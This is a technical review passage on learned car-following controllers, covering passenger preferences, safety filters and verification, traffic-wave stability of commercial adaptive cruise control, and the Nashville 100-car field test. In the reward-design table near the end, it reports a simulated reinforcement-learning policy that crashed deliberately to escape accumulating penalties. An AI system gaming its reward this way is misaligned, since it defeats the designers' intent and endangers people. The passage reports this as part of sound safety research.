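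Counts of automated cars struck from behind are not enough to determine how long their gaps should be, because they can include cars hit while waiting at a red light, where following distance played no part. A useful study would include only cars that were moving behind a leader, record their gaps and how hard they braked, and compare the results with those of human drivers on the same roads.

### What riders prefer

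Zhou and colleagues, among others, argue that human-like driving would make passengers comfortable. This argument assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive.

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested that assumption in a simulator. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway and changing lanes when the car ahead slowed. At a later session, they sat as passengers while simulated automated cars drove some of the same tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They were not told that their own style was included. The researchers had altered the scenery and smoothed the steering so that participants would not recognise their own drive.

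One study scored how defensive each driving style was, using measures such as distance and time headway to the car ahead, braking distance and speed in turns. Participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 chose a style other than their own in at least one task.

In each task, 80 to 93% of participants also preferred the style they thought was most like their own, but 46 to 67% failed to identify the style that actually was. Theconnection between the defensiveness of the preferred style and the style they thought was theirs was strong, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation between the defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs and that of their actual style was only 0.40.

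The preference for more defensive driving is less clear for following distance. It was significant in only two of the four test tasks, one on the expressway and one at a junction with traffic lights. In the other expressway task, where a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, participants on average preferred a style slightly more aggressive than their own. Several had driven more defensively there than the "defensive" car. One of them, shown their own driving, said it left more room than they would have.

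The statistics also overstate the strength of the evidence. The main test treats about 60 ratings as independent, although they came from 15 people who each rated several tasks, and one person's ratings are likely to be similar. The participants were 18 to 31 years old, and the simulator did not move, so they could not feel the braking. Basu and colleagues also point out that they offered only a few driving styles, so they learned which of those styles people liked best, not what people would ideally want.

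Other work supports the broad finding. *MAVERIC* (2023), which describes a method for adapting a car's driving style to its user, reviews earlier studies in which the car's aggressiveness strongly affected people's preferences. In one, passengers in a car driven by a hidden person trusted a defensive style more. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) found that people again struggled to recognise their own style in a simulator and generally rated it below calmer ones. That study covered how a car moves within its lane, so it is stronger evidence about how well people know their own style than about gaps.

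These results weaken the case for learning a gap from the owner's driving, and *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* cites the study by Basu and colleagues to support its move away from imitation. Someone who follows at 1 s may prefer 1.5 s as a passenger and believe they leave that gap when they drive. A reward inferred from recordings of that person's driving would produce the wrong gap, even if it explained the recordings accurately.

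Zhao and colleagues used drivers' pedal presses under adaptive cruise control to adjust the gap. These presses come closer to measuring how a person wants to be driven, but the drivers are still supervising the car and may judge a gap differently from a passenger who is reading. Basu and colleagues also changed several features of the driving at once, so their ratings don't show whether a passenger would prefer a gap of 1.5 s or 2 s. Testing this would require rides that differ only in the time gap, with every gap above a safe minimum and some rides in which the lead car brakes.

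## Safety layers and formal verification

Engineers often add a safety filter to keep a learned controller from crashing. The learned policy proposes an acceleration at each step, and the filter overrides it when the car comes near a limit such as a minimum time gap. The emergency rule that Abassi and colleagues added to their longer formula is a simple example.

An engineer can analyse a safety layer's rule without understanding the network. The rule applies in every state, whereas a reward penalty for collisions makes crashes rarer in the states that training covers. Some rules, such as the RSS distance, also have a proof of safety.

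### A controller learned in modes

Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019), in *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, examined whether a controller learned from people could be proved safe. They used a multi-mode hybrid automaton (MOHA), which switches between several simple driving formulas. A program learns it from NGSIM recordings in four steps:

1. It sorts each combination of speed, relative speed and gap into one of ten groups with k-means, so that a recorded drive becomes a string of symbols with the times between them.
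2. It learns an automaton from these strings, that is, a set of states with rules for moving from one to the next.
3. It merges states that occur in similar sequences into a few modes.
4. It fits an acceleration formula to the driving in each mode.

The formula is

acceleration = C₁ × Δv + C₂ × (s − α − βv)

This is the gap-control formula of adaptive cruise control with different symbols. In a single-mode version, C₁ is 0.0425, C₂ is 0.0051, α is 22.37 m and β is 0.1 s. These values produce weak responses, with only 0.05 m/s² of braking added when the car is 10 m too close.

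Lin and colleagues then translated the controller for SpaceEx, a model checker. A model checker calculates a set containing every situation the cars could reach, whereas a simulation follows one drive at a time. If the set contains no collisions, none can happen in the model. SpaceEx accepts only linear conditions, but the translation is exact because the borders between the ten groups are flat. The team also had to add transitions for changes that never occurred in the recordings, and these lead back to the automaton's initial state. Their translator automatically writes the resulting model, which is about 1,500 lines long.

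In the model, the lead vehicle could drive at any speed and brake at any rate within set limits. Verification with SpaceEx did not show that the learned controller was safe on the highway or in town. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the lack of near-collisions in the training data.

A failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one, because the calculated set also contains some situations that the cars can't reach. But a car using the single-mode formula does crash, even behind a leader driving at a steady speed. With the printed parameters, a car that starts at 33 m/s, its top speed in the model, 150 m behind a leader holding 22 m/s never brakes harder than 0.5 m/s². It hits the leader after about 15 s, still closing at nearly 8 m/s. Even when the car is travelling at 33 m/s and about to touch a stationary leader, the formula brakes at only 1.68 m/s² according to the paper, or about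 1.53 m/s² with the printed parameters. The model allows 4 m/s².

### Adding a braking state

The team added a state that brakes at the full 4 m/s² and tried two triggers for it. The first is a time gap, for example 2 s on the highway. The second was meant to be the braking distance, v² / (2 × 4), but the square is not linear, so they replaced one of the two speeds with the highest speed in the model:

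braking starts when s < v × v_max / (2 × 4)

With a top speed of 33 m/s, the "braking distance" trigger equals v × 4.1 s, where v is the car's speed, so it is a time gap of 4.1 s. At 25 m/s, it keeps the car 103 m behind the leader. Lin and colleagues found the trigger safe but advise against it, because cars with such long gaps follow the leader poorly and cause traffic jams.

With either trigger, SpaceEx proved the learned controller collision-free in both settings. It proved the same for a follower whose accelerations were arbitrary whenever the braking state was off. The proof therefore comes from the braking state rather than anything the controller learned, so engineers can retrain the learned part without proving safety again.

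The next table gives the likeness scores on NGSIM recordings without and with the braking state. PD is a simple feedback controller of the kind used in adaptive cruise control.

| Controller | Whole-trajectory error | One-step error | Jerk in whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOHA, several modes | 0.1083 → 0.1037 | 0.0316 → 0.0329 | 0.0037 → 0.0373 |
| MOHA, one mode | 0.1124 → 0.1089 | 0.0317 → 0.0329 | 0.0029 → 0.0323 |
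| PD | 0.1387 → 0.1391 | 0.0543 → 0.0488 | 0.0438 → 0.0380 |
| Plain network | 0.3451 → 0.2411 | 0.0408 → 0.0423 | 0.0047 → 0.0359 |

The braking state made the multi-mode controller's single predictions slightly worse but its whole trajectories slightly better, probably because it stops the car from drifting too close to the car ahead. That would also explain why the plain network, which drifted most, improved most.

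The braking state raised the controller's average jerk tenfold, closer to the human drivers' average of 0.0574 but still below it. The averages don't show how the jerk is distributed. The controller's increase comes from sudden full braking, whereas drivers make many small corrections, and errors in the recorded positions add to their figure.

Lin and colleagues don't state which time gap triggered braking in the likeness test. Zhu and colleagues' fitted curve for Interstate 80 puts half of the headways below 1.53 s, even with the leader's length included. A car that braked fully below 2 s would brake much of the time in such traffic, which would probably have increased its error. The likeness scores may therefore come from a controller with a shorter trigger than the one used in the highway proof.

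### What the proof assumes

In the highway setting, the leader never drops below 22 m/s and never accelerates. Neither car brakes harder than 4 m/s², the follower starts 150 m back, and it responds without delay. These assumptions make the task easy. A follower at 33 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² behind a leader at 22 m/s closes the gap by 15 m before the speeds match, and a 2 s trigger gives it 66 m.

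The same trigger fails if the leader may brake hard. Suppose both cars travel at 33 m/s, 66 m apart, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The leader stops in 68 m, so the follower has 134 m to stop but needs 136 m. A response time of one second adds 33 m to the distance the follower needs.

In the urban proof, the leader may travel as slowly as 3 m/s and the follower as fast as 22 m/s. At those speeds, the follower needs a 45 m gap to match the leader's speed, but a 2 s trigger provides only 44 m. The proof must therefore depend on a longer time gap, which the paper doesn't state, or on some other difference from the highway model.

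### Control barrier functions

A braking state is either on or off. A control barrier function allows a gradual correction. It is a quantity h that measures the remaining safety margin and is negative when the state is unsafe. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use adaptive cruise control as a main example, with the margin

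h = s − τv

This is the gap minus the distance the car covers in the time τ. They set τ to 1.8 s, from the "half the speedometer" rule. The filter has to keep h from falling below zero, and it does so by limiting how fast h may shrink. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* treats several forms of this limit. The simplest, which *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) applies to the same task, is

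rate of change of h ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive constant. With κ = 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 m may shrink at up to 5 m/s, a margin of 1 m at up to 0.5 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all. The gap changes at the rate Δv and the speed at the rate a, so h changes at the rate Δv − τa. Putting this into the condition gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ (Δv + κh) / τ

Suppose the car drives at 25 m/s, 46 m behind a leader and closing at 2 m/s. The margin is 46 − 1.8 × 25 = 1 m, and the upper limit on acceleration is (−2 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.8 = −0.83 m/s². If the learned policy proposes −0.2 m/s², the filter replaces it with −0.83 m/s², but it would leave a proposal of −1 m/s² unchanged.

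Car following has only one action, so the filter takes the lower of two accelerations. With several actions or constraints, it solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic programme, to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Ames and colleagues also include the driver's set speed in this problem as a goal that the car may miss, but treat the time gap as a constraint it must always meet.

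### Limited brakes

The formula can require more braking than the car can produce. In a simulation by Ames and colleagues, a car approaching a slower leader kept its 1.8 s headway but exceeded comfort limits for acceleration and braking.

The guarantee fails if a filter simply caps the braking. Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s towards a stationary queue and the policy proposes no braking. With κ = 0.5, the filter's acceleration limit falls below zero when h drops to 50 m, at 95 m from the queue. Stopping in that distance takes at least 3.3 m/s². A policy with the 3 m/s² braking limit that Zhu and colleagues used would therefore hit the queue, even though it had satisfied the barrier condition at every moment up to the 95 m point.

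Ames and colleagues therefore derive a second margin that includes the braking limits of both cars. It is positive only when the follower can still keep its time gap without exceeding its braking limit. They give an exact version, which ignores rolling resistance, and a simpler one that keeps the follower farther back than necessary.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) shows how common it is in dense traffic for ordinary barrier filters to start braking too late. These filters look only a step or two ahead and let the safety margin shrink by a fixed fraction per step, whatever the speed, but stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

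For each proposed action, their filter predicts what would happen if every car then braked fully to a stop along its own lane, and finds the smallest clearance between them. It permits the action only if this clearance stays positive and doesn't shrink too fast. Otherwise, it looks for the closest action that passes. Full braking always passes if the cars start in a state from which they can all stop safely. In the queue example, a car that can brake at no more than 3 m/s² needs 104 m to stop, so this filter would brake before the gap reached 104 m.

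The team tested the filters on deliberately unsafe policies, each of which drove all the cars on a simulated roundabout or intersection. Without a filter, the cars had 1.39 collisions per kilometre. With the filter that looked ahead to a standstill, they had none. With a filter that used the same exact vehicle shapes but the ordinary condition, they had 0.61 per kilometre. Every collision under the ordinary filters followed a step in which no available action satisfied the condition. An older design makes the same prediction as the standstill filter but brakes fully whenever an action fails the check. It also had no collisions, but it used full braking 65.7 times per 1,000 decisions, compared with 3.3 for the standstill filter.

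### Filters during training

A policy can also learn with the filter running. The simulated car then never crashes, but the policy may come to rely on the correction. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained a simulated robot to move among obstacles. A policy trained only with a filter did well while the filter was on and much worse without it.

Xu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting from the reward in proportion to how much the filter changes each action. They trained their unsafe policies further with the filter on, partly on maps the policies had not seen, and no collisions occurred during this training. Afterwards, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre with the filter off, down from 0.89. When on, the filter changed 6.1% of actions, down from 13.7%. Policies trained further without a filter, on a reward based on time to collision, had 2.29 collisions per kilometre during training and 0.59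 afterwards.

The barrier condition can also be used only as a reward. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) scored each action by how far it violated the ordinary condition. At a simulated intersection, this worked better than rewards based on distance or time to collision, and depended less on careful tuning. In the later study, the condition that looks ahead to a standstill gave a much larger gain. On the map they were trained on, policies had 0.86 collisions per kilometre with a time-to-collision reward, 0.71 with the ordinary condition and 0.05 with the look-ahead condition. On a new map, however, even the look-ahead policies had 0.59 collisions per kilometre without a filter, so the reward doesn't replace the filter.

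Xu and colleagues also compared their filtered policies with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, which a drone recorded driving a total of 115 km at a roundabout in Aachen. They replaced every vehicle with a simulated one that entered at the same time and speed and followed the same route.

| Measure | Human drivers | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
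| Median jerk | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |
| Time gap at which half enter ahead of a circulating car | 3.89 s | 1.39 s |

The simulated cars had no collisions, but they did not drive like people. Their jerk was almost four times that of human drivers, because neither the reward nor the filter penalised it. They saved about 90% of the time before joining the ring, by entering in front of cars that human drivers would have let pass. The filter has no rule about right of way, so it allows an entry that forces a circulating car to brake, as long as that car can.

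The comparison also leaves out human drivers. Every simulated car obeyed the filter and shared its position, speed and route without delay. A human driver following one of these cars would not have that information. Any clearance of at least 10 cm counted as "safe", but 10 cm is too little if a prediction is wrong.

### Copying a filtered driver

Instead of filtering a learned controller's actions on the road, an engineer could correct every unsafe action in the training data and train a network to copy the result, in the hope that it would need no filter. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, October 2026) tested this approach in simulated car racing. The network copied a planning program that drove close to the edge of the track. A run counted as a violation if the car strayed more than 0.55 m from the centre line or turned more than 90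 degrees away from the track's direction.

| Controller | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert program | 31 of 120 | 5.171 s |
| Expert program with a filter while driving | 0 of 120 | 5.219 s |
| Network copying the expert | 55 of 360 | 5.144 s |
| Network copying the filtered expert | 24 of 360 | 5.189 s |
| Network trained with safety corrections | 7 of 720 | 5.139 s |

The filter removed all of the expert's violations and increased lap time by less than 1%. The network that copied the filtered expert still broke the limits in 6.7% of runs. A filter that makes the smallest possible correction leaves the action at the edge of the permitted range, so even a small copying error can make the network break the limits.

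The method in the last row follows each training step towards the expert's actions with several steps that move the network's own actions towards the nearest safe ones. Most of the benefit came indirectly. The network drove during training and the expert labelled the states it reached, as in dataset aggregation, so a safer network collected better examples. When Cao and Borrelli trained an ordinary copy of the network from scratch on these examples, it broke the limits in 13 of 360 runs, compared with 110 of 360 when another ordinary copy had collected the examples.

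Even the best network broke the limits in 1% of runs, and Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a filter as a fallback. For car following, the result suggests that removing tailgating from the recordings would produce a safer controller, but that the controller would still need a filter.

### Reachability checks of neural controllers

An engineer can also try to prove that the network keeps a safe distance without a filter. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the usual method. A program starts with a range of states, such as every combination of a gap from 30 to 31 m and a speed from 24.9 to 25.1 m/s. It calculates bounds on the network's output over that range, then uses them to calculate a new range that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for each time step. If none of the ranges includes a collision, the controller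 is safe for all those starting states over the period checked.

The ranges tend to grow. Suppose the network's acceleration lies between −1.2 m/s² at the highest starting speed and −0.9 m/s² at the lowest. After 0.1 s, the fastest car travels at 25.1 − 0.12 = 24.98 m/s and the slowest at 24.9 − 0.09 = 24.81 m/s. A program that keeps only the two ranges doesn't record that the fastest car brakes hardest, so it must allow for speeds from 24.78 to 25.01 m/s. Over many steps, this extra width can build up until the range includes a collision no real car would have. The result is then inconclusive, which doesn't mean that the controller is unsafe.

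Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce the slack with a program that can carry the relations between variables from one time step to the next and that splits a range into smaller ones where the limits are too loose. On a standard test case for adaptive cruise control, with a network of five layers of 20 units, it certified 50 time steps in 0.5 s. Four other programs took between 10 and 111 s, and a fifth was inconclusive. On the full set of 12 test cases, the new program certified six of the eight controllers that meet their specification. Its results for a drone and a docking spacecraft were inconclusive.

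The policies of Zhu and colleagues, with one layer of 30 or 100 units, are no larger than this test network, so size alone should not prevent such a check. The network of Mo and colleagues, with about 330,000 weights, is much harder to check. A check that takes half a second is also quick enough to repeat after every retraining.

At the 0.1 s steps common in car following, 50 steps cover only five seconds, less time than the single-mode MOHA formula took to hit its leader. As with SpaceEx, the result also depends on the leader behavior assumed in the model. A proof that a network stays safe behind a leader braking at 2 m/s² would not show that it stays safe behind a leader braking at 8 m/s².

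### The cost in likeness and comfort

A filter that rarely acts hardly changes how a car drives, and how often it acts depends mainly on how its time gap compares with the gaps the policy learned. A policy that copied highD drivers might follow 22 m behind another car at 22 m/s, a time gap of 1 s. If the filter's time gap τ is 1.8 s, the margin is 22 − 39.6 = −17.6 m, and at equal speeds the barrier formula requires braking at 4.9 m/s². The car would brake almost as hard as in an emergency, for no reason its passengers could see, and then settle at a gap of 1.8 s or more, set by the filter rather than by what the policy learned from drivers.

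Lowering τ to 1 s would preserve the human gap, but also its risk in an emergency stop. Even with a filter, the engineer must therefore resolve the conflict between human gaps and stopping distances by choosing τ. The learned policy can be human-like only within the range that τ allows.

A safety proof doesn't ensure that the following gap is sensible. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) lets the time gap grow with speed, and its constraint, as printed, requires a gap of 1.8 × v², which is 871 m at the paper's target speed of 22 m/s.

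How a filter intervenes affects comfort. If the policy outputs −0.2 m/s² and a braking state switches to −4 m/s² one step later, the jerk is −38 m/s³. The barrier filter in the earlier example changed −0.2 to −0.83 m/s², a jerk of about −6 m/s³. A smaller κ makes the filter act earlier and more gently, but more often. With κ = 2 instead of 0.5, the filter would not have acted in that example and would have had to brake harder later.

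### Wrong sensing

All these guarantees depend on correct measurements of the gap and speeds. If the sensor reads the gap 3 m too long, the barrier filter keeps the true gap 3 m too short. This reduces a time gap of 1.8 s to 1.68 s at 25 m/s and to 1.2 s at 5 m/s. If the sensor underestimates the closing speed by 1 m/s, the true margin can fall to −1 / κ, or −2 m with κ = 0.5. A reading that is half a second old also overstates the gap, by 5 m when the car is closing at 10 m/s.

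*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* derives the same kind of limit for an unknown road slope. The margin can fall below zero by up to 1.8 × g × (slope error) / κ, where g is gravity. With κ = 0.5, an unnoticed 2% downhill slope can put the margin about 0.7 m below zero. Small errors therefore weaken the guarantee gradually, and an engineer who knows the largest likely error can add the corresponding distance to the required gap.

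Underestimating the gap causes needless braking. If noise makes the gap appear 1 m shorter, the barrier limit on acceleration drops by only κ / τ = 0.28 m/s². With an on-off braking state, the same error near the threshold triggers full braking, which endangers the car behind.

If the policy and the filter share a sensor that misses the leader altogether, both treat the road as empty, and the filter allows the acceleration whatever the value of κ. A filter with its own sensor could still catch the error.

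*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) includes the uncertainty in the proof itself. Hamilton–Jacobi methods find the largest possible set of safe states, but Xu and colleagues point out that the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of state variables. This rules them out for a roundabout full of cars, but it is less of an obstacle in car following, where speed, relative speed and gap describe the whole state.

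## Effects on traffic and use on public roads

A car's following rule also affects the cars behind it. A drop in speed fades as it passes back through a string-stable line of cars, but in an unstable line it can grow until a car has to stop.

### How a disturbance grows

Suppose three cars travel at 20 m/s. The second and third drivers want a time gap of 1 s and respond to the car ahead 1.5 s late. The first car slows by 4 m/s, to 16 m/s. The second car stays at 20 m/s for another 1.5 s, so it gets 1.5 × 4 = 6 m closer. At 16 m/s its driver wants a gap only 4 m shorter, so the car is 2 m too close. To regain those 2 m in 2 s, the driver slows to 15 m/s. The third driver responds to this 5 m/s drop in the same way, ends up 2.5 m too close and slows to 13.75 m/s. The drop in speed grows from 4 m/s for the first car to 5 m/s for the second and 6.25 m/s for the third.

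If the drivers had responded after 1 s, each would have lost exactly the distance they were willing to give up, and none would have had to slow below 16 m/s. Waves therefore depend on the response time relative to the time gap and on how strongly each driver corrects.

Engineers usually test a controller with a leader whose speed swings regularly up and down. The amplification G is the size of the follower's speed swing divided by the leader's. The line is string stable if G is at most 1 for swings of every length. For the ACC formula from the first section, with gains k₁ on the gap and k₂ on relative speed, time gap τ and no response delay,

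G² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁τ)²ω²]

where ω is 2π divided by the duration of one swing. For this formula, the requirement reduces to a short form of the condition that Wang and colleagues built into their training penalty:

k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2

With the earlier gains of 0.1 and 0.5, the shortest stable time gap is about 1.7 s. A shorter gap needs a stronger response to relative speed, and a delay makes the requirement stricter.

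### Why copying drivers copies their waves

Human traffic often forms stop-and-go waves, which *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) attributes to differences in how people drive. The paper describes ring-road experiments in which waves formed without any obstruction. Training on whole-trajectory error rewards a network for reproducing a driver's late response and the harder braking that follows, and a network that does so will pass on the same waves. Drivers in the highD dataset commonly keep a time gap of about 1 s, which is close to a typical reaction time and leaves them little room to absorb a disturbance.

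Abassi and colleagues calculate that one of the formulas they recovered from NGSIM drivers enlarges a swing lasting 90 s by only 0.65% per car, or 14% over 20 cars. The same formula damps swings shorter than about 39 s.

An engineer can copy the gap that human drivers keep without copying their reaction delay. A controller that keeps a 1 s gap but responds in 0.2 s could damp traffic waves that a human driver would amplify. It would also be less human-like by any measure that compares its accelerations with those recorded from human drivers.

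### Measurements of commercial adaptive cruise control

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested adaptive cruise control (ACC) in seven 2018 car models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a leader that changed speed on a set schedule. They fitted the ACC formula, with an added response delay, to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings. All 14 fitted controllers were string unstable.

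The 14 sets of fitted values also fall well short of stability. They give results between 0.3 and 0.9 in the condition above, which requires at least 2 even before allowing for delay. For the car labelled Vehicle A, at its shortest setting, a speed swing lasting 42 s would grow by about 13% per car with an instant response and by 26% with the fitted delay of 0.95 s. With that delay, a leader's swing of 2 m/s would become 2.5 m/s in the second car and 3.2 m/s in the third. At the longest setting, the same 42 s swing would shrink by 4%, but one lasting 79 s would grow by 16%, so a long gap alone does not make a weakly responding controller stable.

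Gunter and colleagues checked the result with seven copies of Vehicle A in a line behind an eighth car, all at the shortest setting. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph (80 to 71 km/h). Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and handed control to the driver. The drop in speed grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, or about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a slightly smaller final drop of 21 mph. One reason may be that the fit capped the delay at 1 s, and three of the 14 fitted delays lie within a hundredth of a second of that cap.

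European tests gave similar results. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) found that a line of ACC cars was unstable whenever the leader changed speed, and that even small changes in the slope of the road could set off a disturbance. In October 2019 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested ten cars of different brands at 30 to 60 km/h on a proving ground in Hungary. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, report that lines of these cars were also string unstable, and conclude that wider use of ACC in its present form could raise energy consumption and add safety risks. They also describe a drive of almost 500 km on public roads, during which the speed swings in a group of seven assisted cars became uncomfortable and at times risked a rear-end collision.

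These tests show that the systems amplify waves, but not that they amplify them more than human drivers do, a question Gunter and colleagues leave open. In the limited evidence that Ciuffo and colleagues review, three tests with four cars, driving under ACC took more energy than human driving. Later cars are not necessarily better. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) describe a recent car model whose ACC oscillated slowly around its own steady gap, so it could start a disturbance as well as pass one on.

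Some control rules perform better than those in commercial cars, at least in simulation. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) uses the recorded motion of the lead car in one of the European tests and replaces the four commercial cars behind it with simulated ones. Both of the paper's controllers, one linear and one nonlinear, removed every stop-and-go wave that the real cars had produced.

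Shang and Wang keep the ACC rule but change the distance at which the car switches between holding its set speed and holding its gap. In their simulations, a shorter switching distance raised throughput by up to 58.6% and cut speed variation by up to 39.7%, compared with a commercial baseline. But the throughput gain comes from shorter gaps and would be smaller if their safety limit did not assume that both cars brake equally hard.

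### Reinforcement-learned cars in mixed traffic

*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* examines how many cars a lane can carry when some of them use a learned policy. The policy was trained with TD3, a version of DDPG that uses two critics to correct DDPG's tendency to overestimate future reward. The desired time gap is one of the policy's inputs, so a single network can drive with any of several gaps. In the simulation, a second car followed a leader whose speed ranged from 0 to 90 km/h. The second car's motion then served as the leader for a third, and so on until there were 100 trajectories. The IDM represented human drivers. With a desired time gap of 1.5 s, the lane's capacity was as follows:

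| Share of learned cars | Capacity, vehicles per hour | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,596 | |
| 25% | 1,609 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1,614 | 1.1% |
| 75% | 1,632 | 2.3% |
| 100% | 1,716 | 7.5% |

Seventy percent of the gain comes from replacing the last quarter of human drivers, so there would be little benefit during the years when human-driven and learned cars share the road. The study attributes this to the remaining human drivers, whose behaviour limits how much the learned cars can smooth traffic.

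The choice of time gap affects capacity more than the choice of controller. In traffic made up entirely of cars with learned controllers, capacity was 1,773 vehicles per hour when 60% of them kept a 1 s gap and the rest were split between 1.5 and 2 s, and 1,508 when 60% kept a 2 s gap. That difference of 265 vehicles per hour is more than twice the 120 gained by replacing every human driver, but shorter gaps leave less distance for stopping.

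The learned cars also used 29% less fuel per kilometre than the IDM above 50 km/h, but only 1.9% less below that speed, where waves and queues mostly occur. The comparison is with the IDM rather than real drivers because noise in the drivers' recorded accelerations would have inflated their estimated fuel use. The capacity figures are based on a single simulated leader, with no lane changes and one type of vehicle, so a 1% difference between two rows of the table may not be meaningful.

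Cars that exchange data by radio could affect traffic more by driving in coordinated groups. In *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to decide which cars should join a group, including human-driven cars that a neighbour's sensors can track. They found that letting these human-driven cars join without restriction makes the groups so long that disturbances spread further. Their policy limited this in simulation, where messages arrived without delay and every eligible car agreed to join.

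### The 100-car test near Nashville

The largest road test of learned control of this kind took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022. The CIRCLES Consortium put 100 cars into the morning rush hour to smooth stop-and-go waves. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* lists the consortium as four American universities working with Nissan and the Tennessee Department of Transportation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controller and reports that it ran on 100 Nissan Rogues on the last day. However, INFORMS (2023), the operations research society, counts Toyota and Cadillac cars within the fleet of 100, so the number with learned control was probably somewhat lower.

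Jang and colleagues did not want human-like driving. They point out that people often cause the congestion in dense traffic, which makes them poor models to copy. One candidate for the test instead imitated a hand-designed controller that used information about traffic conditions farther down the road. In simulation, the hand-designed controller saved 16.6% of energy, and the imitation, which used only information about its own surroundings, saved 14.5%. The team did not deploy the imitation.

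#### Training and reward

The deployed policy was trained with PPO in a one-lane simulator. The lead car replayed a drive recorded on the same motorway, the learning car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the learning car. The simulated drivers used the IDM, with settings that made them string unstable so that waves would grow as they do on the road. Finding a reward that worked took several attempts.

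| Version | Change to the reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and acceleration | Crashed to escape further penalties; left very long gaps |
| 2 | One point added per step; penalty for gaps outside set limits | Still crashed; traffic as a whole saved no fuel |
| 3 | Fuel use averaged over the car and the 24 behind it | No crashes; kept the longest gap allowed |
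| 4 | Small penalty for long gaps | Reasonable gaps; fuel economy of all cars up 23% |

The first result occurred because every step brought a penalty, so a crash that ended the drive early gave the best available score. The third version stopped the crashes by counting the following cars' fuel and looking further ahead, but the most fuel-efficient car still stayed as far behind the car ahead as it could.

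#### What the policy saw and controlled

Versions 1 to 4 set the acceleration directly and used the gap and the leader's speed as inputs. The fifth version, which went on the road, chose the set speed and one of three gap settings (roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 s) for the Nissan's own ACC, and did not use the gap or the leader's speed as inputs. The manufacturer's software did the car following. This restricted what the policy could do, but it let the team use many more cars.

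The policy's main inputs were the car's speed, its recent accelerations, the current ACC settings, whether a vehicle was within about 80 m ahead, and a target speed. It did not receive the distance to the vehicle ahead. A central server, the Speed Planner, supplied the target speed from commercial traffic data, which averaged all lanes over stretches of 500 to 800 m and arrived about three minutes late. Below 60 mph (97 km/h), the policy also received target speeds for points 200, 500 and 1,000 m ahead. Above 60 mph, a second network took over, because the first would have cut average speed by more than a quarter in free-flowing traffic.

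The final reward at each step was

reward = 1 − c₁ × acceleration² − c₂ × (speed − target speed)² − c₃ × average fuel use − c₄ if the gap is outside its limits

with the fuel use again averaged over the car and those behind it.

#### Safety limits

The ACC kept control of the brakes, so the stock safety functions stayed in place whatever the policy chose. After complaints from test drivers, the team also limited the set speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average over the last second. Every setting also had to fall between 20 and 73 mph. Each car had a trained driver, from a group of 170 recruits.

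These arrangements made the test safer but limited what it can show about learned car following. A conventional controller, not a neural network, chose how hard to brake for the car ahead, so the test is evidence about a learned supervisor of such a controller.

#### The five days

On Monday, more than 80 Nissans drove with their ordinary ACC for comparison. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the learned controller ran in more than 80 cars, but the direction of travel was misread at some locations and the server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday, the server responded slowly or not at all. The full fleet ran without a reported fault only on Friday.

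#### What the cameras measured

A system of 276 cameras recorded every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the road, producing about 600,000 trajectories each morning. The team sorted the recorded vehicles by their distance behind the nearest controlled car, because traffic differs too much from day to day for a simple comparison of days with and without the controller.

Speed variation and estimated fuel use were lower for vehicles close behind a controlled car and rose with distance. Jang and colleagues also measured how widely speeds and accelerations were scattered in slow traffic on Friday. They used the determinant of the covariance matrix, which grows with the square of the area that the points cover. It was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 m behind a controlled car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 m behind, so the area was about 16% smaller for the closer vehicles.

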